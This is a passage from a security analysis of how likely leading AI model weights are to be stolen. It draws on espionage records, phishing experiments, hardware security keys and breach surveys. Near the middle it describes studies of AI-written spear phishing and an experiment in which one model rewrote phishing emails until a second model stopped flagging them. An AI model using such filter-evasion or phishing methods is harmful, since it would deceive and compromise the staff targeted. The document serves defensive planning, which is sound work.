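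The rate also fell after the 1980s. Fifty cleared people began spying in that decade, or five a year, compared with 37 from 1990 to 2015, or 1.4 a year, although the cleared population was of broadly similar size. Some recent spies may not have been caught yet, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Herbig attributes the surge of the 1980s partly to young enlisted men who volunteered to spy for money and usually failed. Moscow also became a less common buyer. The Soviet Union was the recipient in 39 of 80 attempts by people who began spying in the 1980s, and Russia in only 9 of 77 by those who began later.

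The number of spies therefore depended on who wanted secrets and who was willing to sell them, as well as on how many people had access. The reverse could happen in an AI program. If its model became more valuable, p could rise several times over even if nobody else gained access.

### What the records miss

Herbig writes that there are "undoubtedly" more cases that were never made public and others that were never discovered. The list has also grown slowly, from 117 people in PERSEREC's first report in 1992 to 173 in its third in 2008. Some of the 36 people added since then had begun spying decades earlier. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student, and she later worked as a lawyer for several government agencies. American prosecutors did not make the charges against her public until 2013. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn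 spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009.

Of the 155 people on Herbig's list who succeeded in passing information, 56 did so for five years or more. Spying for that long gives investigators many chances to catch the spy. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, someone who spies for ten years has a 65% chance of being caught. An engineer who copies the weights a single time might face that 10% chance only once. The share of thieves who go undetected could therefore be much larger for weights than for traditional secrets.

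Prosecutors may also avoid a trial that would expose classified information or the methods used to catch the spy. Herbig includes people who pleaded guilty to lesser charges when the evidence of espionage was clear, but she can include only cases that appear in public sources.

A list of spies also leaves out people who take secrets home without meaning to pass them on. The job site ClearanceJobs describes Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee who took secret hacking tools home between 2010 and 2015 to work on them and advance his career. Russian malware then compromised his computer. Izaak Kemp, an Air Force contractor, kept about 2,500 pages of classified material at home, which police found during an unrelated raid. An AI researcher who takes model weights home to finish an experiment creates much the same danger as a thief, at least if someone breaks into his computer.

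However, the records include thefts that wouldn't work on weights. Ten of the 62 people without clearances relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see, but nobody could memorize a terabyte of weights. Sixteen others passed only unclassified information. These cases are a reason to start from the lower figure of 0.5 per million, before adding anything for undetected thefts.

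### Why an average over all clearances misleads

Most cleared people hold a Secret or Confidential clearance and may never see anything a foreign government would pay much for. Of the 138 cleared spies, 95 held a Top Secret clearance when they began. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives 1.36 million Top Secret holders out of 4.25 million cleared people in 2015. If that share held throughout the period, the yearly rate was about 1.0 spy per million Top Secret holders and 0.2 per million other cleared people. The gap may be partly because agencies watch Top Secret holders more closely and catch more of the spies among them.

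Even Top Secret is a broad category. Suppose that one of the two cleared spies a year comes from a group of 20,000 people whom foreign agencies pursue especially hard. The rate in that group would be 50 per million, a hundred times the average, while the rate for the other 3.98 million would be only 0.25 per million. The published totals can't confirm or exclude this, because they don't show whom the agencies targeted. People who can copy the weights of a leading AI model plausibly belong in such a group, and an average over millions of clerks, mechanics and soldiers is weak evidence of their rate.

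The records also give a weak hint that the staff of outside organizations are riskier than the government's own. Among the people who began spying after 1990, 45 worked for the military, the civil service or a government contractor. Of these, 14 (31%) were contractors, while contractors made up about a fifth of cleared people in 2013. The difference is small enough to be chance.

There is better evidence that people don't turn independently of one another. Family or friends recruited 30 of the 87 recruits on Herbig's list. Velazquez, for example, recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. Such recruitment weakens a two-person rule, because the recruiter already knows whom to approach.

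### What colleagues noticed

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) looked for warning signs in 83 cases of people who removed Defense Department material without permission, whether or not it was classified. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. That is about 2.6 a year, close to the rate in Herbig's list, but the two studies share some cases, including Montes's, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

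In 32 of the 83 cases, or 39%, someone noticed worrying behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest. In 23 of those cases someone reported it. Twenty-one people had told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing, usually a friend or colleague. Twenty had suffered a setback at work that contributed to the decision, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance. Money was the most common motive, in 40 cases, but few of the thieves showed signs of debt, so a credit check would have missed most of them.

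These figures suggest that colleagues can give useful warning, but they don't show how many thefts such warnings prevent, because the study left out anyone whom a manager talked out of stealing. Jaros et al. also relied on public sources, which often omit what investigators knew, so people may have noticed more than the 39% suggests.

The study has no comparison group either, and honest people also get demoted, complain and behave oddly. Suppose a program has 500 holders, 1 in 10,000 of them becomes a thief each year, and colleagues notice 39% of the thieves in time. If colleagues also raise concerns about 1% of honest holders each year, the program will investigate about five innocent people a year and find a thief about once every fifty years. Managers could easily stop taking the reports seriously long before they find one.

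Physical checks might do more. In the 45 cases where the method is known, 17 people carried material out in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid it on their bodies. Ten used email or fax, and ten memorized what they wanted. Jaros and colleagues therefore recommend random inspections and fewer places where staff can print or copy sensitive files. Insiders can also carry out very large amounts of data. Jaros and colleagues cite allegations that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took 50 terabytes home over two decades, as much data as fifty copies of a one-terabyte model.

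### What reliability programs find

People who handle American nuclear weapons face much closer supervision than ordinary clearance holders. The military's Personnel Reliability Program certifies people for mental stability, alertness, technical competence and reliability, according to ClearanceJobs (2025). RAND takes this program as a model for SL4. The Moynihan Commission describes yearly reviews for the most sensitive jobs that include an interview, a urine test, psychological testing and a credit check.

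In 1992 GAO reported that the program had permanently removed less than 4% of its staff a year over the previous several years, for reasons that included substance abuse and negligence. A 1985 report in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* gave a figure of about 5,000 people removed a year, based on Defense Department records cited by the scientist Herbert Abrams.

A removal rate of 4% is 40,000 per million, about 80,000 times the rate of caught spies. The two rates measure quite different things, since a soldier who drinks too much is rarely a thief. But the removal rate shows how often supervisors find people unfit for a very sensitive job after they have passed an initial check. An AI program that applied the same standard to 500 people with access to the weights might remove up to 20 of them a year. If a program has never removed anyone, its staff may be unusually reliable, or its managers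 may not be looking for problems.

Initial screening rejects few people by comparison. The Moynihan Commission cites a 1993 PERSEREC study in which more than 96% of the Defense Department's clearance decisions were favorable. Some people who expect to fail presumably never apply, so screening keeps out more people than this figure shows. But a program that removed 4% of its staff every year would have removed about 18% of any starting group after five years, far more than the initial check rejects.

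### What screening and monitoring change

None of these records compares theft among screened and unscreened people, so they can't show how much screening lowers p. The best comparison in the nuclear field concerns drugs and alcohol. Operators of civil nuclear plants have to test their workers, and the NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 1999*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the results:

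| Type of test | Tests | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 69,139 | 934 | 1.35% |
| Random, during employment | 54,457 | 140 | 0.26% |
| For cause | 736 | 120 | 16.3% |

People who already had access tested positive about a fifth as often as people who were seeking it. Screening had removed some users, and the threat of random tests probably deterred others, though the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Tests for cause, which follow a specific concern, found almost as many users as random tests did, with about one seventy-fourth as many tests.

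Monitoring would not necessarily cut theft by the same factor of five, because drug use is fairly common and a cheap test can detect it, while an intention to steal is rare and leaves no trace to test for. The lesson that applies better to theft is that a specific concern is worth following up, provided the program can handle the false alarms.

Hiring checks miss people who decide to steal only after they are hired, and continuous checks can help find them. Only nine of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues are known to have sought a particular job in order to steal, so even a perfect hiring check would have stopped few of them. The government has since moved from occasional reinvestigation toward constant automated checks of records. About 4.18 million employees and contractors were under such checks in fiscal year 2025, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security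 Agency's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). Automated checks can pick up an arrest or a bankruptcy but are much less likely to detect a grievance.

### Thieves who arrive through hiring

The Defense Department's record may understate the risk of infiltration at private companies, which hire faster, check applicants less and often let staff work from home. North Korea has exploited this by placing technology workers in remote jobs under false identities. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, had been sentenced to 102 months in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her house so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

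These workers mainly want wages, so we can't infer the number of thefts from the number of companies involved. But their jobs also give them access to company systems. In June 2025 the department described a case in which one of them obtained export-controlled data from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. An ordinary background check may not help, because it examines the record of the real person whose identity the worker stole. Meeting a new employee in person and checking their face against their documents is a better safeguard.

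The risk of infiltration depends on how many people a program hires as well as how many it employs. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 new holders is an impostor who intends to steal. A program with 500 holders that replaces a fifth of them each year makes 100 hires, so it has a 1.0% chance each year of admitting at least one impostor. A program that reaches the same size by growing from 50 holders to 500 in one year makes 450 hires, which raises the chance that year to 4.4%.

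### Why company data give no rate

Companies suffer far more insider incidents than the espionage records show, but nobody publishes the figures needed to calculate a reliable rate. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division has collected insider cases for two decades. Its researchers found that many people who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving, which is a good reason to withdraw access as soon as someone resigns. But the collection includes only known incidents and doesn't count the employees who could have stolen and didn't.

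Commercial surveys have different flaws. The Ponemon Institute's studies of the cost of insider incidents, for example, include only organizations that have already had an incident, so their averages can't show how often a typical company has one. They also combine carelessness with malice, so a large number of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that many people stole something. Companies that sell monitoring software have sponsored these studies.

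Court cases don't show how often insiders steal from companies either. The Cato Institute (2021) estimated that about 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born people in the United States was caught each year in an espionage-related crime, and that companies were the victims in only 16.3% of espionage cases. A company that discovers a theft can dismiss the employee quietly or sue, and neither appears in a count of criminal convictions.

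### A range for one person's yearly risk

The records give a minimum rate. Any higher estimate depends on assumptions about undetected thefts and how strongly people target the holders of weights. The table shows what four rates would mean for programs of two sizes.

| Yearly rate per holder | Assumptions | 50 holders | 500 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | Every thief is on record, and holders resemble the average cleared person | 0.0025% | 0.025% |
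| 1 in 100,000 | Holders resemble Top Secret holders, and one thief in ten is on record | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | The same, and holders are ten times as likely to steal because of what they can reach | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | The same, but a hundred times as likely | 4.9% | 39% |

The lowest rate is almost certainly too low for an AI program. Using it means assuming that every theft or leak is detected, and that engineers who can copy one of the world's most valuable files are no more tempted than an average soldier with a Secret clearance. The rate is also based on people who went through government investigations, which most employees of private companies have not. Grimes's lowest estimate from exposed secrets, about 4 in a million, is eight times higher.

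The highest rate, 1 in 1,000 a year, can't apply to cleared people in general, because 4 million people would then produce 4,000 thieves a year, and only two a year are on record. If one thief in ten is on record, there are 20 a year, so the rate could hold for a group of at most 20,000 people, and a group that large would have to include every cleared spy in Herbig's data. A program with 500 holders could fall within such a group, so the espionage records don't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for it.

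Two assumptions separate the ends of the range. The one about undetected thefts has some support, because many spies worked for years before anyone caught them. The other, the multiplier for targeting, is based only on judgement, and it accounts for the whole difference between a 0.5% and a 39% yearly risk at 500 holders.

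## Phishing experiments and workforce size

An honest holder can lose a login through phishing, in which an attacker sends a genuine-looking message to get the reader to click a link, open a file or type a password into a forged page. An employee has about a 1 in 20 chance of clicking on a single phishing email, and an attacker can keep sending them. Even the highest estimate of a holder's yearly chance of stealing the weights is far lower than that.

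If N people receive such an email and each independently has a 5% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.95^N. The table also shows the chance of a leak under two assumptions about what happens after a click.

| Recipients | At least one person clicks | Leak, if each click has its own 2% chance of reaching the weights | Leak, if 2% of programs have a flaw that turns any click into a leak |
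|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 39% | 2.0% |

Once a phishing email goes to about a hundred people, adding more recipients hardly changes the chance that at least one clicks, because someone almost certainly will. However, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), a click alone is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security systems check links and block automatic downloads.

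Once a click is certain, whether adding more holders still raises the risk of a leak therefore depends on what a click leads to. If the outcome depends on how well each victim's own laptop and account are protected, every click gives the attacker another chance, and the risk keeps growing with the number of holders. If it depends on one flaw in the program's network, it makes no difference who clicks or how many people do. The risk then levels off, and the program can lower it only by fixing the flaw.

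### When organizations phish their own staff

The 5% figure is close to the average in a large experiment described in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). A logistics, finance, transport and IT services company with more than 56,000 employees sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff over 15 months. The staff knew that their employer sometimes ran such exercises but not that this one was under way. They clicked on 5.7% of the emails, and for 4.1% of the emails they went on to do something dangerous, such as typing a password into a forged page or enabling the hidden program in an attachment.

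Over the whole period, 32% of the staff clicked at least once and 25% did something dangerous at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click on every email, 37% would have clicked at least once and 7% at least twice. In fact 10% clicked at least twice, so some people were more prone to clicking than others. Part of this variation between people came from the experiment, because only two thirds of the staff saw a warning above the emails.

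Taking the repeat clickers off the access list would help less than their share of clicks suggests. They made up about a tenth of the staff and accounted for just over half of all clicks, but the other nine tenths still clicked on 3.1% of their emails. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients clicks is 96%. The benefit would be smaller still in practice, because security staff can't know in advance who will click twice.

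In a second experiment, at the hospital system UC San Diego Health, even more people clicked. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. In the first month 9.7% clicked on a phishing link, and by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once. About 26% had clicked at least twice and 3.5% at least four times. Hundreds of people who had ignored the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

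These cumulative figures suggest that even a very short access list does not reliably protect against phishing. If five people were as likely to click as the hospital's staff, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would click within eight months. At the company's rate of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one person would take such an action within 15 months is 77% for a group of five and 99.7% for a group of twenty.

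Click rates depended heavily on the wording of the email. At the hospital, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. If an attacker sends the message to 20 people, the chance of at least one click is 31% for the first message and 99.9% for the second. An attacker with a persuasive message therefore gains little by emailing more people.

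Neither experiment found that training helped much. At the hospital, staff who saw training material after clicking had an average failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of staff who saw none. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. At the company, staff who were sent to a training page clicked on 3,593 emails, compared with 3,087 for those who weren't. Some who saw the page told researchers that it had made them feel safe. Warnings worked much better, cutting the click rate from about 10% to 3.5%. With 20 recipients, that lowers the chance of at least one click from 88% to 51%, but with 100 it only lowers it from almost 100% to 97%.

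Both sets of figures cover only people who received the email. The hospital set its mail system to let the simulated messages through, whereas a spam filter would stop many real ones. The staff also differed from those of an AI developer, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to software companies or very small organizations. Engineers may click less often, but attackers would probably write to them more carefully than the researchers did to their subjects.

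### Phishing emails written by AI

Careful phishing emails used to take time to write, which protected large workforces a little because an attacker could write them for only a few people. AI has removed much of that work. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written phishing on the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their software searched the web for each email address, used freely available models to write a short profile of its owner, and then wrote a personal message. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents.

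The researchers sent the AI's messages to 3,310 people, and 10.0% clicked. Among people whose message arrived, 10.4% clicked, compared with 3.7% to 4.1% for generic emails and 24% (24 of 99) for emails that a senior researcher wrote by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

The test was in some ways easier on the staff than a real attack might be. The university had warned them that an exercise was coming, and the researchers used models small enough to run on their own equipment. But the researchers also put their server on the spam filter's list of trusted senders, so the click rates don't reflect any protection the filter would have given. That protection may be slight, since the filter flagged one email when the researchers exposed it to 3,949 of them.

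An earlier experiment found no gap between AI and human experts. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested emails on 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails and 54% for both the AI's emails and those by human experts. With about 25 people per group, each 54% figure could be off by 20 percentage points. The researchers recruited the volunteers mainly around universities, with a $5 gift card, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", so they had more reason to click than an employee at work. The German experiment is the better guide to a workforce, though the models in both are well behind the best available in late 2026.

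Earlier work had compared emails that weren't tailored to each person. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested a few templates on about 9,000 university employees, and those written by AI worked about as well as those written by professionals. Sending tailored attacks to real targets raises ethical problems, so *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious various emails looked instead of measuring clicks. Such ratings can show whether an email is convincing, but not how many busy employees would click on it.

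One round of AI-written emails to 50 holders would cost about $1.50 and, at the click rate in the German experiment, have a 99.5% chance of at least one click. At the human researcher's rate, emails written by hand to only five holders would still have a 75% chance. AI therefore adds the most risk for large programs, where tailoring a message to everyone used to be too much work.

AI may also help defenders. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classify 381 emails. It was right 97.25% of the time and flagged no genuine email as phishing. If a filter stopped 97.25% of phishing emails, the chance of at least one click among 100 recipients with a 5% click rate would fall from 99.4% to 13%. But an attacker can test messages against a filter before sending them. In an experiment that Czybik and colleagues describe, one AI model rewrote each email in response to a second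 model's criticism until it no longer looked suspicious.

### When more staff means faster detection

A larger workforce also contains more people who might notice an attack and report it. The company in the Zurich experiment gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. On average, about 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In the last five months of the experiment, staff reports also exposed 252 real phishing campaigns. Software sorted the reports, so specialists handled only about one and a half emails a day.

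Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and at least one report would arrive within five minutes "with high probability". That probability is high only near the top of their range. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. The chances in the last column are based on office staff who often used computers, who reported 22% of the simulated emails.

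| Recipients | At least one click | At least one report within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 11% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 89% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An early report is much more likely with 100 recipients than with 20, while a click is already likely with 20. Extra recipients in this range therefore help the defenders more than the attacker. But the attacker chooses the number of recipients. An attacker who writes to five carefully selected engineers has only a one-in-nine chance of triggering an early report, whether the company employs 50 people or 5,000.

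Reports help only if they arrive before the attacker has done serious damage. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2022) published a minute-by-minute account of an attack on its staff that July. In under a minute, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's login page. The first reports reached the security team about a minute after the messages went out. Within three minutes the team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake page, and within nine it had warned everyone. The page stayed online for 37 minutes, and the team reset the stolen passwords after 48.

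A response this fast could be enough to stop a theft of model weights. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and an output limit would stretch that to months or years. But it would come too late to protect a small secret, such as a password that gives access to other systems, and three Cloudflare employees had already typed their passwords into the forged page.

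### How a hardware key makes a stolen password useless

Many companies ask for a second proof of identity besides a password, usually a six-digit app-generated code that expires within about a minute. The attackers who targeted Cloudflare used a phishing page that immediately sent them each password through the messaging service Telegram, then asked the employee for a code. The attackers could type both into the real login page before the code expired.

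The codes would have let the attackers in, but Cloudflare doesn't use them. Every employee has a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer. It works as follows:

1. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers for that site alone. The site stores one of them, the public number, and the private number stays inside the key.
2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
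3. The employee's browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. The employee touches the key, which uses its private number for that address to produce a signature covering both the challenge and the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public number it stored. It lets the employee in only if the challenge and the address are its own.

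On a forged page, the browser passes the forged address to the key. The key has no private number for that address, so it can't produce a signature that the real site would accept. This protection, called origin binding, works even if the page fools the employee, because the browser checks the address and the employee has no code to give away.

The three Cloudflare employees who entered their passwords were about 4% of those who received the message, almost the same as the share of dangerous actions in the Zurich experiment. The attackers tried to log in with the stolen passwords and failed. Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, a communications company, and SecureWorld (2022) reported that it affected customer accounts. The comparison is useful but not controlled, since the two companies' staff and defenses differed in other ways. Cloudflare also sells some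 of the security products that it credits in its account of the attack.

In July 2018 Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that attackers had not successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since early 2017, when it began to require hardware keys instead of one-time codes. At a 5% click rate, a single email to everyone at Google would produce more than 4,000 clicks, so staff never clicking can't explain the lack of successful attacks.

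Eighteen months without a takeover among 85,000 people amounts to about 127,500 person-years. At the usual 95% level of confidence, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 42,000 per person per year. At that upper limit, the yearly risk of a hijacked account is 0.1% for a program with 50 holders and 1.2% for one with 500. At rates this low, the risk again grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. These estimates rely on the company's own statement, which covered only "reported or confirmed" takeovers and so leaves out any that nobody noticed.

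### What the keys leave open

One reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that hardware keys only push attackers toward other methods. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, agreed that keys don't stop every kind of attack but thought they were worth using anyway. Intruders got into OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026, so AI developers have good reason to look at those other methods too.

An attacker can steal a session instead of a password. After an employee logs in, the site gives the browser a session token, a long random string that keeps the employee logged in from page to page. Anyone who copies the token can often use the account until the session ends. Malicious software on a laptop can copy the token, and a security key can't prevent this because the employee has already logged in. A developer can make sessions short, tie each token to one device, and require employees to touch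 the key again before sensitive actions such as copying weights.

Taking over an employee's whole computer is more dangerous, because the attacker could wait for the employee to log in with their security key and then work from that machine. Only the defenses against malicious insiders, such as output limits and a two-person rule, would then remain. After collecting the password and code, the forged Cloudflare page would have downloaded AnyDesk, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely. None of the employees got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the program.

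A security key also needs someone to touch it, so it does little to protect service accounts, whose passwords an attacker may be able to read from an engineer's hijacked laptop. An old system that still accepts a password and a one-time code as a fallback leaves a similar weakness, because the attacker will use the fallback.

An attacker's simplest way around a security key may be to call the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost one, and ask the staff to register another. If they agree, the attacker has a valid key, and the strength of the original no longer matters. If 5% of employees lost or broke a key each year, a company with 20 employees would get one such request a year, probably from someone everybody knows. A company with 5,000 would get 250, about five a week, and the help desk would have to judge many of them by phone without knowing the caller.

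The size of the whole workforce matters even if only 20 of the 5,000 employees can reach the weights, because the same help desk serves everyone. A developer can avoid much of this risk by giving those 20 employees spare security keys, replacing their lost keys only in person, and requiring a second staff member to approve each replacement. The help desk then could not let a caller into an account that can reach the weights.

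## Breach surveys: organization size, suppliers and configuration errors

Unlike phishing experiments, which test one kind of attack, breach surveys cover every kind and record what happened to real organizations, from five-person firms to multinationals. In the latest British figures, a firm with ten times as many staff is roughly twice as likely to suffer a rare kind of breach. If risk rose in proportion to the number of people, it would be about ten times as likely. The increase could be steeper for a program that adds people, because larger firms tend to have better security and a program can't assume that its own security will improve as it grows.

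### Large firms report more breaches, but not in proportion

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissions a yearly survey of businesses about the cyber attacks they noticed in the previous 12 months. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The last column of the table covers only incidents that count as crimes under British rules.

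| Size of business | Staff | Noticed a breach or attack | Victim of a cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1–9 | 42% | 17% |
| Small | 10–49 | 46% | 24% |
| Medium | 50–249 | 65% | 41% |
| Large | 250 or more | 69% | 48% |

If a typical micro business has five staff, and each person independently adds the same chance of a cyber crime, the 17% rate for micro businesses would imply a rate of 67% with 30 people and almost 100% with 250. The actual rates are 24% for small businesses and 48% for large ones, so the risk grows far more slowly than the number of staff.

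A firm's sector matters about as much as its size. In information and communication, probably the sector closest to an AI developer's business, 63% of firms noticed an attack, compared with 31% in retail and wholesale.

These overall figures are a poor guide to leaks, because DSIT counts an attack even if the firm's defenses stopped it. Most of the attacks are phishing, which already reaches most medium-sized firms, so the share can't rise much further with firm size. Other kinds of attack are rarer, so their rates could differ more between medium-sized and large firms.

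| Type of breach or attack | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38% | 60% | 63% |
| Malicious software | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Staff opening files or networks without permission | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Phishing hardly rises between medium and large firms, while the other three rows roughly double. The last row is the closest to an insider taking weights, although it includes staff who open a file by accident. It rises from 3% at medium firms to 6% at large ones. If a typical medium firm has 100 staff and a typical large one has 1,000, growth in proportion to staff would bring the figure for large firms to 26%. It would be 14% even if the typical large firm has only 500 staff.

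That 6% is about nine of the 155 large firms in the sample, and the 3% is about nine of the 296 medium ones. With so few cases, the true ratio could be well above two, or there could be no difference.

Smaller firms may also miss more incidents because, as DSIT suggests, their monitoring may be less sophisticated. If medium firms noticed only half of the cases where staff opened files without permission, and large firms noticed all of them, the true share would be 6% in both groups. Large firms may also underreport, since the person who answers the survey for a firm with thousands of staff may not have heard about every incident.

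Better security at larger firms could hide a real effect of headcount. In the same survey, 76% of large businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 21% of micro businesses. If a firm has ten times as many staff as another, but its security makes each person one fifth as risky, its total risk is only twice as high. The doubling that the survey shows is therefore consistent with risk rising in proportion to headcount when security is held fixed. An AI program that grew from 50 people with access to model weights to 500, with the same rules and security team, would have ten times as many people without the fivefold reduction in risk per person.

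The survey also counts staff rather than people with access, so its results can't directly show how the risk to one file grows with the number of people who can reach it.

### Why the typical breach says little about the worst one

DSIT asked businesses how much their most disruptive breach had cost them. The median answer was £0, half of the answers fell between £0 and £200, and one in twenty was above £4,000.

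In September 2025, ransomware stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives an estimated loss of £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organizations. That would come to about £3,100 for each of the 612,000 British businesses that DSIT estimates had noticed a breach or attack. One attack can therefore cause greater losses than hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

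Such a quantity has what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that rare, extreme cases make up much of the total. Human height has no heavy tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as average, so adding one person to a sample barely changes the mean. The mean breach cost in a survey depends largely on whether the sample includes a disaster, and it usually doesn't. If one business in 10,000 suffered a disaster each year, a survey of 2,112 businesses would have only a 19% chance of including at least one. DSIT warns that rare, expensive incidents are hard to measure with a survey of this size.

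Cyber crimes were also unevenly spread among the businesses that suffered them. The median victim suffered three in the year, but the mean was 19 because a few firms suffered a great many. A planner who used only the mean would think the crimes were more evenly spread than they were.

Counts of blocked emails and lost laptops therefore reveal little about a program's chance of losing the weights. The theft of a leading model would be among the most severe incidents, and a program could have years of minor incidents whether its chance of such a theft is high or low.

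### Suppliers and partners

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects incident records from almost a hundred organizations, including investigators, police forces and insurers. The latest edition of its report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorized person definitely obtained data, so unlike the British survey, it leaves out failed attacks.

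A third party played a part in 48% of these breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Verizon uses "third party" very broadly, to include suppliers that stored the victim's data, had a connection to the victim that let the attacker in, or only sold the victim software with a flaw in it. The 48% figure is therefore a weaker argument against sharing weights with other organizations than it first appears.

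Software flaws probably account for a large share of third-party breaches. Attackers used them to get in in 31% of the breaches that didn't begin with an error or an insider's misuse, or about 28% of all breaches. If between half and all of these count as third-party breaches, they make up 14 to 28 of the 48 percentage points attributed to third parties. An organization that shared nothing with anyone would still face this risk through the software it buys.

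The remaining cases are closer to the situation of a program with several performers. In a 2025 campaign, attackers obtained access tokens belonging to customers of Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the sales software Salesforce. A token is a string of characters that lets one program into another without a password. The attackers used the tokens to take customers' data from Salesforce, so a customer could lose data without any break-in on its own network. Tokens like these count as effective access, as service accounts do, and may be held by a supplier that nobody thought of as having access.

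Verizon classes someone as a partner only if they started the incident, and it found few such cases. Outsiders exploited suppliers' weak security far more often than suppliers stole from their customers. This gives a program choosing performers reason to worry more about the security of a university's servers than about the loyalty of its professors, although theft by a partner may be harder to discover.

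Suppliers can be slow to fix security problems. Verizon found that in cloud accounts run by third parties, half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions were still open after almost eight months. Half of the missing or faulty second login steps were fixed after about a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs. At the slower pace, a performer could pass an inspection in January, make a mistake in February and still have the problem in September.

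According to DSIT, only 15% of British businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% look further down the chain. Even among large businesses, only 48% review their immediate suppliers. One interviewee, whose large firm houses clients' computers in its buildings, said that "what they run on it is nothing to do with us". If a developer put a copy of its weights on a customer's machine in such a building, it would be relying on the customer to secure the machine, and the people with physical access would take no interest in what was on it.

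The 48% also doesn't measure how much risk each extra partner adds. If none of the third-party breaches would have happened without the third party, suppliers raise the total number of breaches by 92%, since 48 is 92% of 52. Spread over 100 suppliers, that is less than 1% each. But most suppliers, such as caterers and software sellers, hold nothing worth stealing, while a performer with a full copy of the weights is more like a second headquarters. The average supplier's risk is therefore a poor estimate of a performer's. The earlier calculation fits performers better because it gives each one a separate chance of a leak.

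### What the insider share leaves out

Insiders played a part in 12% of the breaches in Verizon's collection, down from 18% a year earlier. Most of them made mistakes, which account for nearly 9% of all breaches, while deliberate misuse of access accounts for just under 4%, or 766 cases. The most common motive for misuse was convenience, at 60%, where people broke a rule to get their work done, perhaps by sending files to a personal account. Money was a motive in 33% of the misuse cases, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. By these figures, insiders who meant to profit or do harm were behind about 1.4% of all breaches.

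Malicious insiders may still be a significant threat to weights. Their share of known breaches can fall when outsiders become busier, even if insiders steal as often as before. Verizon also added thousands more cases this year from public extortion campaigns and ransomware gangs, which lowers the insiders' share because outsiders were responsible for nearly all of them.

Verizon's regional figures depend heavily on who supplies the records. Insiders appear in 20% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 12% in North America and 1% in both Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. Staff in Asia are unlikely to be 20 times as careful or honest as staff in Europe. Verizon says that what it sees in a region depends on disclosure laws and on where its contributors work. Outsiders account for 100% of the 7,152 breaches it recorded at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, which can't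 be true of small firms in general.

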